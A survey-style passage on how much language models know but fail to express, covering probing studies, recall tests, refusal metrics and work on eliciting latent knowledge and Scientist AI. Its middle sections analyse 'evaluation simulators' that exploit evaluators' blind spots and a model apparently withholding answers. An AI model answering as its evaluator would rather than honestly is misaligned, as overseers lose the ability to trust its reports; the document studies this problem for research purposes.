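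For many purposes, we don't need to settle whether a model really has beliefs. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes language models as having "quasi-beliefs", a term that doesn't imply they have minds. A hospital that wants to know which patients a model will recommend for screening only needs to identify a quasi-belief that predicts the recommendation. It should still check how the recommendation responds to a new test result.

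## How much do language models store that they cannot answer, and can they tell?

Counting a language model's wrong answers doesn't show how many facts it stores but often fails to produce. To find these facts, some researchers train probes on the model's activations, and others search for prompts that elicit them. Both groups have found such facts, but how many they find depends heavily on how they count.

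### Ranking answers instead of producing them

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well scores taken from the model rank possible answers. They collect right and wrong answers to a question about the fact, score each one, and calculate

K = (right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right-wrong pairs).

If K is 1, every right answer outscores every wrong one. K depends on the scoring function. An *external* function uses only the probabilities the model gives to words, while an *internal* function may use its activations. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if some internal function gives a higher average K than every external function, by a statistically significant margin.

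One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. For the model Gemma 2 9B, they compared two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs:

| Score | Top answer | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| probability of producing the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
| the same, adjusted for length | BMW | 2 of 8 |
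| probability of "True" when asked if the answer is correct | BMW Group and Volvo Buses (tied) | 5 of 8 |
| probe on the activations | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

The full study covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers from the model and added the right one if it was missing. They had trained the probe on other questions, mostly ones the model could answer. The probe gave a higher K than the best external function in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its K was 40 per cent higher on average, which is the difference between 0.5 and 0.7, for example. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama.

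The model got 56 per cent of the questions wrong in all 1,000 attempts. For about one in six of these, or 9 per cent of all questions, the probe still ranked the right answer above every wrong one. A probe that ranked answers at random would do as well if each question had only five different wrong answers, but 1,000 attempts at an obscure question probably produce many more.

Accuracy rose from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent when the probe chose among the model's own answers, and to 32.0 per cent when the right answer was always among the candidates. Most of the possible gain was therefore missed because the model never generated the answer that the probe would have picked.

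The 40 per cent figure may be too high, because the definition compares the probe with every possible external function and Gekhman and colleagues tried only three. In Llama, asking the model whether an answer was true performed fairly close to the probe, and Llama's gap would have been much larger without that function. The probe was also trained on about 2,000 questions, while the external functions had no training. The activations contain information that a trained linear predictor can use, but it is still unknown whether the model could put that information into words after similar training.

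*Revealing economic facts* (2025) slightly reduces the worry about training. Linear models trained on activations and a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's text answers did, especially for less common statistics. Some did so without any labelled examples of the statistic they were estimating. The result held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasoned at length before answering.

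### What else a probe might be reading

A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly might only be detecting how hard the question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) compared probes on a model's own activations with probes on other models' activations for the same question. On standard tests, both predicted about equally well whether the first model's answer was correct. The researchers suspect that different models mostly get the same questions right, which would hide any advantage of probing the model that gave the answer. Question difficulty is less of a concern for *Inside-Out* because its probe ranks answers to a single question, so the difficulty is the same for each answer.

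A probe might also detect recall rather than truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, argue that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something. Some hallucinations (fluent but false statements) have activations that largely overlap with those of true statements, so standard detectors miss them. The activations of other hallucinations form separate clusters and are easy to detect. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found that models encode information about the truth of their outputs, but that probes generalise only between tasks that need similar skills. This limited generalisation counts against uniformity, one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria for a belief. Servedio et al. (2025) add that much of the earlier evidence came from artificial sentences, which may be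 easier to classify than the text models write.

Even a probe that works may add little to what the output already reveals. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measures this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Adding activations to information from the output raised AUROC by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model on multiple-choice questions. The gains were below 0.005 on a task about whether certain identifiers existed in a database, where predictions from the output were already close to perfect. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than simple facts about the prompt did, which was within the noise. A model need not represent whether its answer is correct, because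 that depends on the world.

### Facts that models complete but do not recall

Calderon and colleagues compare prompts instead of reading activations, so they can test models whose weights are secret. They built a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the band Love and Money. Two questions give the model the original passage up to the missing name, and either let the model continue or ask for the name. Four are ordinary questions without the passage, of which two ask for the bassist, in different words, and two ask for the band. The other four are multiple-choice versions of those four.

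A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable replies are correct. Calderon and colleagues then say that a model

- *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of the two priming tasks, and
- *knows* a fact if it passes all four ordinary questions.

They test encoding without thinking, meaning without written intermediate steps, so that a model can't pass by working the fact out from others. They test knowledge both with and without thinking. This gives five profiles, shown here with the percentage of facts in each for four of the 13 models:

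| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27B | Gemma3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| encoding failure | no | no | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| recall failure | yes | no | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| direct recall | yes | yes, without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| recall with thinking | yes | only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| inference without encoding | no | only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

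The frontier models, Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, encode 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. But when they answer without thinking, they fail to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts despite encoding them. In the Gemma family, encoding failures fell from 85 to 23 per cent as models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, while recall failures rose from 13 to 32 per cent. Recall failures can rise with size because a model that stores very little has few facts it could fail to recall.

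### One success or four

The two definitions are not equally demanding. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of passing each question about each fact, with or without the passage, and the results are independent. Then:

- It passes at least one of two priming tasks with probability 1 − 0.1² = 0.99.
- It passes all four ordinary questions with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66.

The model would encode 99 per cent of the facts and know 66 per cent, even though the passage made no difference. GPT-5's figures are close to these, at 95 and 62 per cent. The first calculation assumes that results for the same fact are independent, which is unlikely. If the model passed every question about 90 per cent of the facts and none about the rest, both figures would be 90 per cent.

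Calderon and colleagues chose the definitions deliberately. One successful completion is enough to show that a fact is in the parameters, whereas knowledge shouldn't depend on phrasing or direction. They also checked some of their choices:

- They varied the pass mark. Even when a model needed 99 per cent correct replies to pass, frontier models encoded nearly all the facts.
- They ran 104 comparisons between the two phrasings of a question and found no significant difference in how often models passed.

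Neither check is conclusive. The second compares averages, and a model can have the same average on two phrasings but fail on different facts. If it failed on a different 10 per cent of facts with each phrasing, it would pass both for only 80 per cent. Calderon and colleagues don't report a test in which encoding and knowledge require the same number of successes.

Roughly half of GPT-5's failures to recall facts it encodes come from requiring it to answer in both directions. Among the facts it encodes, GPT-5 passes all four questions for about 65 per cent (61.6 / 95.3), a failure rate of 35 per cent. It passes both direct questions, which ask for the name that comes later in the passage, for 82.9 per cent, a failure rate of 17 per cent. The direct questions are the fairer comparison because the priming tasks also ask for the later name.

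The definitions could also explain some of the results on rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro encodes 99.5 per cent of facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5 per cent from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it encodes, it recalls 84.6 per cent of the popular ones and 63.3 per cent of the rare ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty with rare facts is recall. But if the chance of passing any question were 0.95 for popular facts and 0.8 for rare ones, again independently, encoding would be nearly 100 and 96 per cent, and knowledge 81 and 41 per cent. Rare facts would be harder on every question, and the stricter definition of knowledge would magnify the difference.

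### Reversed questions

The comparison between direct and reverse questions avoids this problem because a model has to pass both phrasings in either direction. All the models except Gemini-2.5-Flash recalled fewer facts when the question was reversed. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of encoded facts with direct questions and 74 per cent with reverse ones. But when the questions were multiple-choice, the reverse ones were easier than the direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Blind guessing can't explain this, since a model guessing among four options would get more than half of eight replies right only about 3 per cent of the time.

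This is the clearest case of a belief that depends on the question. Theories of question-sensitive belief allow a language model to know where Oasis first played but not which famous band started at the Boardwalk. However, the multiple-choice result is a problem for Hoek's version. "Was it Oasis?" is part of "Which famous band was it?" His constraints therefore imply that a model that says yes to Oasis and has any view on the larger question can name the band, just as they implied that Juliet could finish dialling in the phone booth. Kipper and colleagues' account can handle both cases because it ties belief to circumstances, and being given a list of options is a different circumstance from being asked an open question.

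Calderon and colleagues infer that models have learned the association in both directions and only fail to retrieve it. Another explanation is that when the options include Oasis, the model can start from Oasis and follow the link to the Boardwalk, the direction in which it learned the fact. It needs a link from the club to the band only when it has to produce the band's name itself. That would fit the evidence from Coda-Forno and colleagues that the two directions can be separate entries. Some options are also easy to eliminate, such as Friends Again as an answer to "Which band did Bobby Paterson form with three former members of Friends Again?"

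### What thinking recovers

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they encoded but couldn't recall directly. It helped most where direct recall was weakest. In GPT-5, the gap between direct and reverse questions shrank from 9 percentage points to 2.

It isn't obvious why thinking should help with a fact that takes only one step to state. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations:

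- Thinking makes the replies more varied, so one of them is more likely to be right.
- The model infers the answer from other facts. For example, it may recall that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club.
- The model writes down related details that help it retrieve the stored fact, much as people retrace their steps to remember a name.

More variety can't be the main explanation for these models, because thinking also made it more likely that most or all of the eight replies were right. Replies became less consistent in the Gemma models, which had no such training and wrote out steps only because the prompt asked for them. To separate retrieval from inference, Calderon and colleagues looked at facts the models didn't encode. Thinking recovered at most 20 per cent of these, which suggests that it mainly retrieves facts the models already encode.

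That comparison is weaker than it looks, because facts that fail both priming tasks are probably harder in every way. Under the four-question rule, a small improvement recovers a larger share of the missing facts when those facts are easy. If thinking raised the chance of passing each question from 0.90 to 0.96, the share of facts known would rise from 66 to 85 per cent, which would count as recovering more than half of the missing facts. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 on harder facts would recover only 7 per cent of the missing facts.

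### Asking for everything at once

These tests can only find facts that someone thought to ask about. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) instead tell a model to list all the facts it knows about a subject, such as a person or an event. They check the list against Wikipedia and up to 20 web pages, then compute two scores. The first is the share of the model's statements that these sources support. The second, which we call coverage, is the share of the sources' facts that the model listed.

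Of the 20 models tested in September and October 2026, Gemini 3 Flash covered the largest share of the facts in the sources, 34.9 per cent, and the sources supported 64.0 per cent of its statements. GPT-5 Nano was the most accurate, with 92.8 per cent of its statements supported, but it covered only 8.9 per cent of the facts.

The method measures which facts a model lists, which depends on how cautious the model is as well as on what it stores, so we shouldn't infer that the models lack the other two thirds of the facts. The sources contain about 110 facts per subject on average, but the prompt suggests giving as few as 5 or 10 for less popular subjects. When Giordano and Razniewski changed the suggested numbers, GPT-5.4's coverage ranged from about 21 to 27 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 17.2 per cent at low reasoning effort and 30.6 per cent at high effort, partly because it left 90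 of the 500 subjects blank at low effort and only 15 at high effort. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 out of 100 people but for at most 16 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that it deliberately held back, perhaps because of its safety training.

They also asked the models about 100 things that don't exist, such as an underground railway in Dresden. The right response was an empty list, but GPT-5.4 invented facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

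### Recognising a name

A model could avoid such inventions if it had an internal signal of whether it can answer and acted on that signal. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found part of such a mechanism in two Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They used sparse autoencoders to look for features active only for known entities or only for unknown ones. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The features that best separated known from unknown entities did so for all four kinds.

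To find out whether these features affect refusals, the researchers changed them in the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model:

- Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It could also make the model refuse a question about a famous player.
- Removing that feature's direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals.
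- Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the model invented facts about a made-up player after previously declining to answer.

The unknown-entity feature also weakened later layers' attention to the name. Those layers normally pick up facts about the entity and carry them to the end of the question, so the feature interferes with recall itself. This is good evidence of a causal role, but the researchers used a very large intervention, shifting the activations by about twice their normal size. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

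Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the model before chat training, which suggests that chat training attaches refusals to a signal that already exists. Without such training, the signal may never affect the output. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained only to predict classical Chinese text. Its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model, was 2.39 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones. But the model used more words of uncertainty when it knew the answer than when it didn't, because in classical texts those words are a matter of style.

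Recognising an entity is also different from being able to answer a given question about it. A model can recognise Oasis without knowing who sold the tickets for their first gig. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues in which the mechanism for recognising an entity appeared to be separate from those that retrieve facts about it. A model can therefore answer whether it knows a fact without checking what it has stored, and it can wrongly answer yes or wrongly answer no.

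Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal of whether an answer is correct. Among questions that a small Gemma chat model chose to answer, one feature distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 (chance is 0.5), so it is useful but far from reliable.

### A signal that comes too late

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied why models answer when their activations contain signs that they shouldn't. From the scores that a model gives to possible first words or word fragments of its reply, the researchers calculate a margin:

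Δ is the highest score for any fragment that begins an answer, minus the highest score for any fragment that begins an abstention, such as "I don't know".

If Δ is at least 0, the model leans towards answering. The sign of Δ matched what the model then did in 97.6 per cent of cases. Across ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81. Even so, Δ was at least 0 for 27 per cent of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 per cent in a Qwen model to 41 per cent in a Gemma model.

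Every component of the network raises or lowers Δ. To find the ones that matter, Nguyen and colleagues gave each component an adjustable gate and trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They added pressure to open all the gates, then pressure to close them all, and kept the components whose gates resisted this pressure, typically about 5 per cent of the total. The components that promote answering act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Amplifying the abstaining components as much as 1,000 times hardly reduced the number of unsupported answers.

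A small classifier trained on the activations of these components decided correctly whether to answer 12.2 percentage points more often than a decision based on Δ, and it abstained wrongly 2.5 times less often. So the components carry information about answerability that is missing from the model's output. This resembles hidden knowledge, with the same caveat that the classifier had extra training.

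In these tests, a question is unanswerable if it has no definite answer, or if it comes with a text that doesn't contain the answer. A question about a fact that the model stores but can't recall would count as answerable. The signal may therefore indicate whether a question has an answer rather than whether the model can give it.

### Refusing the right questions

In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) use only a model's outputs to test whether it can tell which questions it cannot answer. Their Refusal Index is the rank correlation between the probability that a model refuses a question and the probability that it gets the question wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse a harder question, and 0 if refusals are unrelated to difficulty.

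We can't observe these probabilities from a single reply, so Pan and colleagues use two rounds. The model may refuse questions in the first round, but has to answer those same questions in the second. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions, then gets 32 of those 40 wrong when it has to answer. It gets 28 of the other 60 wrong. Its error rate is 80 per cent on the questions it refused and 47 per cent on the others. If we assume, as Pan and colleagues do, that the two probabilities are related as a bell-shaped joint distribution implies, the Refusal Index is about 0.5.

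Five open-weight models had an average index of 0.48 on questions drawn from Wikipedia, close to this example. The average fell to 0.32 when the questions were mixed with others whose accompanying text lacked the answer, and to 0.24 when that text contradicted itself. Pan and colleagues also used four prompts that made models more or less cautious. The prompts changed accuracy and refusal rates a great deal, but the index much less. A model told to be careful refuses more often without getting much better at choosing which questions to refuse.

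Across 16 models, accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index, and model size was not strongly related to the index. The developer mattered more. Claude models and most Qwen models did better than their accuracy predicted, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models did worse. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking may have changed.

The index treats facts a model doesn't store the same as facts it stores but can't recall, since both lead to wrong answers in the second round. But a model that doesn't store a fact should look it up or refuse to answer, while one that does may only need to think first. Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models could recall 10 to 20 per cent of facts only by thinking. They point out that to choose when to think, a model must detect that direct recall isn't enough. None of these refusal tests measures whether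 models can do that.

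## Can an AI system be built so that its answers report its beliefs?

Tests of a finished model don't always show what it believes, so some researchers want to build systems whose answers report their beliefs from the start. This is hardest for questions that the developers can't answer themselves. Suppose a drone streams its camera and laser-scanner readings to a person on the ground. The person can't interpret the scanner's points, but the drone's software can use them to infer the size and shape of nearby objects. If the person asks whether there is a cable ahead, they can't tell a correct answer from a plausible but wrong one.

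In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu gave the name "eliciting latent knowledge" to the problem of training a system to report what it knows, including facts that its trainers can't observe.

### Beliefs as a causal model

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formulate the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe a system's surroundings with a causal influence diagram, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Some variables describe the world, one is the system's answer, and one is its score in training. In their main example, a weather reporter receives a question and measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects the measurements, but no instrument records it.

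The reporter *observes* the variables whose arrows lead directly into its answer, and all others are *latent* for it. The developers also observe only some variables, and the training score can depend only on those. They don't observe sunshine, so no arrow can run from it to the score.

The agent's beliefs are a second diagram with its own probabilities, which may differ from the true one. Let o be what the agent observes, and Pr_A the probability according to its own diagram. If the question is about a variable Y:

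- the answer y is *truthful* if Y really has the value y;
- the answer y is *honest* if Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′.

A football referee may rely on assistants who are right 99 per cent of the time. If they wrongly report an offside and the referee repeats it, the decision is honest but wrong. Another referee might make an honest mistake by ignoring a correct report in the false belief that the assistants have taken bribes.

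An honest answer is therefore a best guess, which can depend on how the question divides the possibilities. In the urn example, an honest system could answer "blue" when asked what colour the marble is, but "no" when asked whether it is blue.

Friedl and colleagues assume that agents make the best possible use of their models, ignoring the limits on computation that stop the chess player. The agent's diagram then determines its best guess about every variable, and the only open question is whether the agent reports that guess. They also assume that the agent and the developers use the same variables. If a question refers to something with no counterpart in the agent's model, it isn't clear what an honest answer would be.

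### When correct feedback is enough

Suppose a video review catches every wrong offside decision, and the referee earns a point for each right one. A referee who thinks a player is offside with probability 0.9 expects to earn 0.9 points by saying "offside" and 0.1 by saying "onside", so the honest answer is the better choice. Rewarding true answers therefore also encourages honest ones, even if some honest answers turn out to be false.

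Friedl and colleagues also prove that honest and truthful answers coincide if an agent is capable enough and observes enough to determine the answer. The proof relies on Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's theorem that an agent must have learned the causal structure of its environment if it acts optimally however that environment changes. The theorem applies to almost all environments in which the agent makes one decision that affects only its score, so it does not cover a chatbot whose answers change what users do and therefore how they rate it.

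Human checkers also make mistakes. Suppose an engineer labels programs as correct or buggy, and an agent scores a point for each label that matches the engineer's. If the engineer mislabels a random tenth of the programs, an agent that always gives the true label scores 90 per cent, and no agent can expect to do better because the mistakes are unpredictable. But if a tenth of the programs have a kind of bug that the engineer always misses, an agent can score 100 per cent by calling those programs correct and labelling the rest truthfully.

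Friedl and colleagues define an *evaluation simulator* as an agent that answers as its evaluator would. They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every agent that acts optimally under all conditions is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest.

### The impossibility result

Now suppose that the training programs contain only bugs that the engineer can find, so that every label is right. After training, the agent meets a program with a subtle bug:

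| Program | Engineer's label | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| in training, no bug | correct | correct | correct |
| in training, obvious bug | buggy | buggy | buggy |
| after training, subtle bug | correct | buggy | correct |

Training can't distinguish the two agents:

1. The evaluator is always right in training, so both agents give the same answers and receive the highest possible score.
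2. A training method that is indifferent between agents with the highest score may produce either of them.
3. In some situation outside training, the evaluator makes a mistake, and the simulator repeats it.

No such method can guarantee an honest agent, even with perfect feedback. Friedl and colleagues present this as a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it later.

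This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training may produce an evaluation simulator, but not how likely that is. Training methods in use may favour some solutions, such as simpler ones, and the theorem doesn't establish whether this helps honesty. The theorem also doesn't cover feedback based on an agent's internal states, which Friedl and colleagues leave for future work. But that approach has a similar difficulty. If researchers train a probe on labels that an engineer got right, the probe may learn to read what engineers would believe, because that fits the labels equally well.

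### A world model and a machine that answers

A training method could avoid the theorem by favouring honest agents. The most developed proposal of this kind is Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe as a system that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. It has two parts:

- The *world model* generates causal theories that might explain the data. Each theory's weight is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives to the data. The prior halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down.
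- The *inference machine* is a neural network that takes a question and a possible answer. It estimates the answer's probability by averaging over the theories, and it keeps no memory from one question to the next.

Keeping the world model separate from the inference machine separates what the system believes from what it can answer. Bengio and colleagues compare the world model to the rules of Go, which fit on one page, and the inference machine to the large neural network a program needs to play well. The inference machine can practise on examples generated by the world model, so more computing power should improve its answers even without new data. They use the term "computational uncertainty" for doubt that more computation would remove, which is the only kind of doubt the chess player with two minutes left has.

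The design avoids goals because a system with a stake in the outcome may have a reason to slant its answers. LawZero, a nonprofit developing the design, argues in *The Case for Scientist AI* that training assistants to please people teaches them to care about the effects of what they say, which leads to problems such as flattery.

### "X" and "someone wrote X"

Most language models learn from text in which true and false statements look alike. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires the training data to distinguish two kinds of record. A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, the output of a program that has run, or a proven statement. A *communication act* records that someone said something, along with the source and date. If the Flat Earth Society claims on its website that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward,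 the record that it made the claim is true even though the claim is false. Anything that isn't clearly a factual observation counts as a communication act.

Whenever someone makes a claim, the system must also treat the claim's truth as a latent variable that may help explain why they made it. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that each of three independent authors will make it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. After two of them make it, the odds that it is true are (0.8 / 0.3)², or about 7 to 1, a probability of 0.88. The probability that the third author will make it is 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.3, or about 0.74. An author who would make the claim whether or not it is true provides no evidence, even though the system can predict that author's words perfectly.

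Users can therefore ask whether X is true or whether someone would write X, and get different answers. A model that only predicts text gives them no separate way to ask whether X is true.

### The argument for honesty

In the 2026 version of the design, a single component called the Predictor answers the questions. Its target is the probability that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would assign, given the same prior and data. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if it approximates this target without regard to what its answers will cause. Their argument has four steps:

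1. Marking the data turns doubtful claims into reliable records of who said what, so the ideal probabilities are well defined.
2. Facts explain text more compactly than a separate account of each statement does. One property of a chemical compound can explain what many authors write about it, so training should favour learning the property.
3. The training objective has a single minimum, at the ideal probabilities, and never rewards an answer for its effects on the world. With enough computation, the Predictor should approach that minimum.
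4. Cases where the Predictor is confident and the ideal reasoner is not then become rare.

Several of these steps are assumptions. Bengio and colleagues support the second step with informal arguments, and they also assume that statements marked as factual will keep their ordinary meanings. A short proof establishes the fourth step, but only if the Predictor converges as stated in the third step. They list the requirements that marked data must meet but give no algorithm for producing such data, and they have not yet tested the argument on a trained system.

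This definition compares the Predictor's answers with those of an ideal reasoner and doesn't mention the Predictor's internal states. The Predictor could therefore satisfy the definition even if its hidden layers contained a conclusion that its answers don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and say they only partly solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

One partial solution is to add a second model, the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements much like those in a chain of thought. The Predictor assigns a probability to each statement and uses those probabilities in the final answer. If an explanation doesn't support its conclusion, the probabilities are inconsistent and the training objective penalises them. This ties the written reasoning to the answer more closely than in an ordinary chain of thought, but it can't capture knowledge the system can't put into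 words.

Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI. For example, the Predictor could learn to use "X is true" to mean "a careful evaluator would accept X". Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the ordinary meaning because that should compress the data better. If so, training favors the ordinary meaning, and the impossibility theorem doesn't apply. But people write what they believe, so a variable for what evaluators believe might also compress the data well. Only experiments can show which meaning a trained Predictor would learn.

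### Other objections to Scientist AI

The 2026 paper also has a theorem about safety. It considers Predictors that would cause a specified harm even with a safety filter, and bounds the probability that training produces one:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with similar loss, and C is an upper bound on how much training can raise that share. The inequality follows almost immediately from these definitions. No one can compute C or R in practice, so the argument depends on reasons for thinking both are small.

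Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot whose filter would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If the errors were independent and each had a probability of 0.01, the probability of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They note that the theorem doesn't assume independence. One shared mistake, such as treating flattery as harmless, could cause all the errors, so the real probability might be much higher.

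A prediction can also change what it predicts. The 2025 proposal was to ask about an imaginary world in which nobody sees the prediction, but that is less useful to people who will see it and act on it. The 2026 version treats the release of a prediction as an event with its own effects. Suppose publishing a forecast that a candidate will win with probability q makes the actual probability 0.4 + 0.3q. The forecast that stays correct after publication is q = 0.4 / 0.7, about 57 per cent. In other cases there may be several such forecasts, or none. For example, a bank may fail if the published forecast is that it will, because people withdraw their money, but stay safe if the forecast is that it is safe. The Predictor's beliefs then don't determine which answer to give, and Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to separate software with explicit rules.

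Critics also doubt that the system would stay free of goals. In an online comment on the 2025 proposal, Raymond D argues that a powerful hypothesis generator would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that mismatches between its world model and reality could then produce something equivalent to persistent goals, even if its predictions were always accurate. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the design will have the same alignment failures as AI agents.

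### A robot that keeps a list of questions

A much simpler approach is to have a language model write down its beliefs as it works. Li, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded in Imagination*, built a planner for household robots, called BeliefAct, that stores its beliefs as a list of questions in ordinary language. Each question has several candidate answers with probabilities that add up to 1. An answer can also have a test and the observation to expect if the answer is right. With made-up probabilities, an entry might look like this:

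| Where is the chocolate? | Probability | Test | Expected observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| in the cabinet | 0.6 | open the cabinet | chocolate inside |
| on the shelf | 0.3 | go to the shelf | chocolate on it |
| in the fridge | 0.1 | open the fridge | chocolate inside |

If the robot opens the cabinet and finds it empty, the model marks the first answer as refuted and moves its probability to the others. The language model compares what the robot saw with what it expected, writes new probabilities, and chooses the next action in the same reply. Bayes' rule would give 0.75 for the shelf and 0.25 for the fridge, but BeliefAct doesn't calculate these numbers. The model can also add, close and reopen questions.

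Li and colleagues tested BeliefAct with Gemini 3.8 Flash in 240 simulated episodes, 30 for each of eight kinds of task. In half of the episodes, objects moved while the robot wasn't looking, for example because a visitor kept taking food from the table. In others, the robot had to find objects, or work out from one or two examples how its owner wanted food arranged. All the methods used the same model and could keep free-form notes:

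| Method | Episodes completed | Completed within 60 rounds | Average rounds | Average rounds when objects moved unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefAct | 86.7% | 75.0% | 61.4 | 44.1 |
| notes only | 84.6% | 67.5% | 66.5 | 51.1 |
| three other planners | 82.5–85.4% | 65.0–67.1% | 65.3–71.7 | 48.6–56.1 |

BeliefAct completed only five more episodes than the planner with notes alone, but it was faster. Li and colleagues compared the methods on 54 episodes with moving objects that all of them solved. Every method took between 11 and 13 rounds before the robot first saw that something had moved. After that, BeliefAct took another 19.8 rounds on average, and the planner with notes took another 24.7. This suggests that the list mainly helps the model revise its beliefs.

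The choice of questions mattered most. When Li and colleagues replaced the model's own questions with fixed ones for each kind of task, episodes with moving objects took 52.7 rounds, slightly more than with notes alone. The value of the probabilities is less clear. Episodes with moving objects took 49.8 rounds when the model ranked several answers without giving them probabilities, but 46.6 when it kept a single answer.

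The beliefs were often wrong. When Li and colleagues compared them with the true state of the simulation, the answer the model rated most likely was right 21 per cent of the time before relevant evidence arrived and 44 per cent afterwards. The model was also overconfident about open-ended rules. In one episode, it gave a 95 per cent probability to a rule separating baked food from the rest. It suggested the correct rule, separating cooked dishes from cold snacks, only after it had placed everything by the first rule and the episode hadn't ended. It then swapped a sugar cookie with some fried chicken and finished in 24 rounds, while every other method ran out of time after 200.

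### How the list compares with question-answer pairs

BeliefAct's list resembles the belief states of Yalcin and Hoek, in which an agent has views on a limited set of questions and can act on an answer only when the right question comes up. But BeliefAct's questions are sentences and theirs are partitions of possible worlds, so only BeliefAct can treat "Is the code on this list?" and "Is the code a three-digit prime?" as different questions. The cells of a partition cover every possible world, so the right answer is always among them, whereas BeliefAct may first have to generate it, as with the cooked dishes and cold snacks.

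Hoek also requires an agent's views on related questions to agree, whereas BeliefAct leaves this to the language model. In one episode, while searching a garden for a chocolate bar, the robot found a waffle that it had earlier put on the breakfast table. This led the model to change its answer to another question, whether a visitor was interfering. Mandy, the criminology student, failed to make a similar connection between murders in Detroit and murders in Michigan, and no rule in BeliefAct prevents the model from making the same mistake.

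BeliefAct's tests specify in advance which observations would count in favor of an answer, and the philosophers' pairs include no such tests. Specifying the expected observations seems useful, since episodes with moving objects took 44.1 rounds with them and 49.0 without. Like any written list of beliefs, BeliefAct's leaves out most of what the system believes, such as that a moose is larger than a golf ball.

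### Checking the evidence before acting

An agent can also have the information it needs and ignore it. Suppose someone asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight. Its search results show one reservation but give a count of two matches. If the agent ignores the count and cancels the reservation shown, it may cancel another person's flight.

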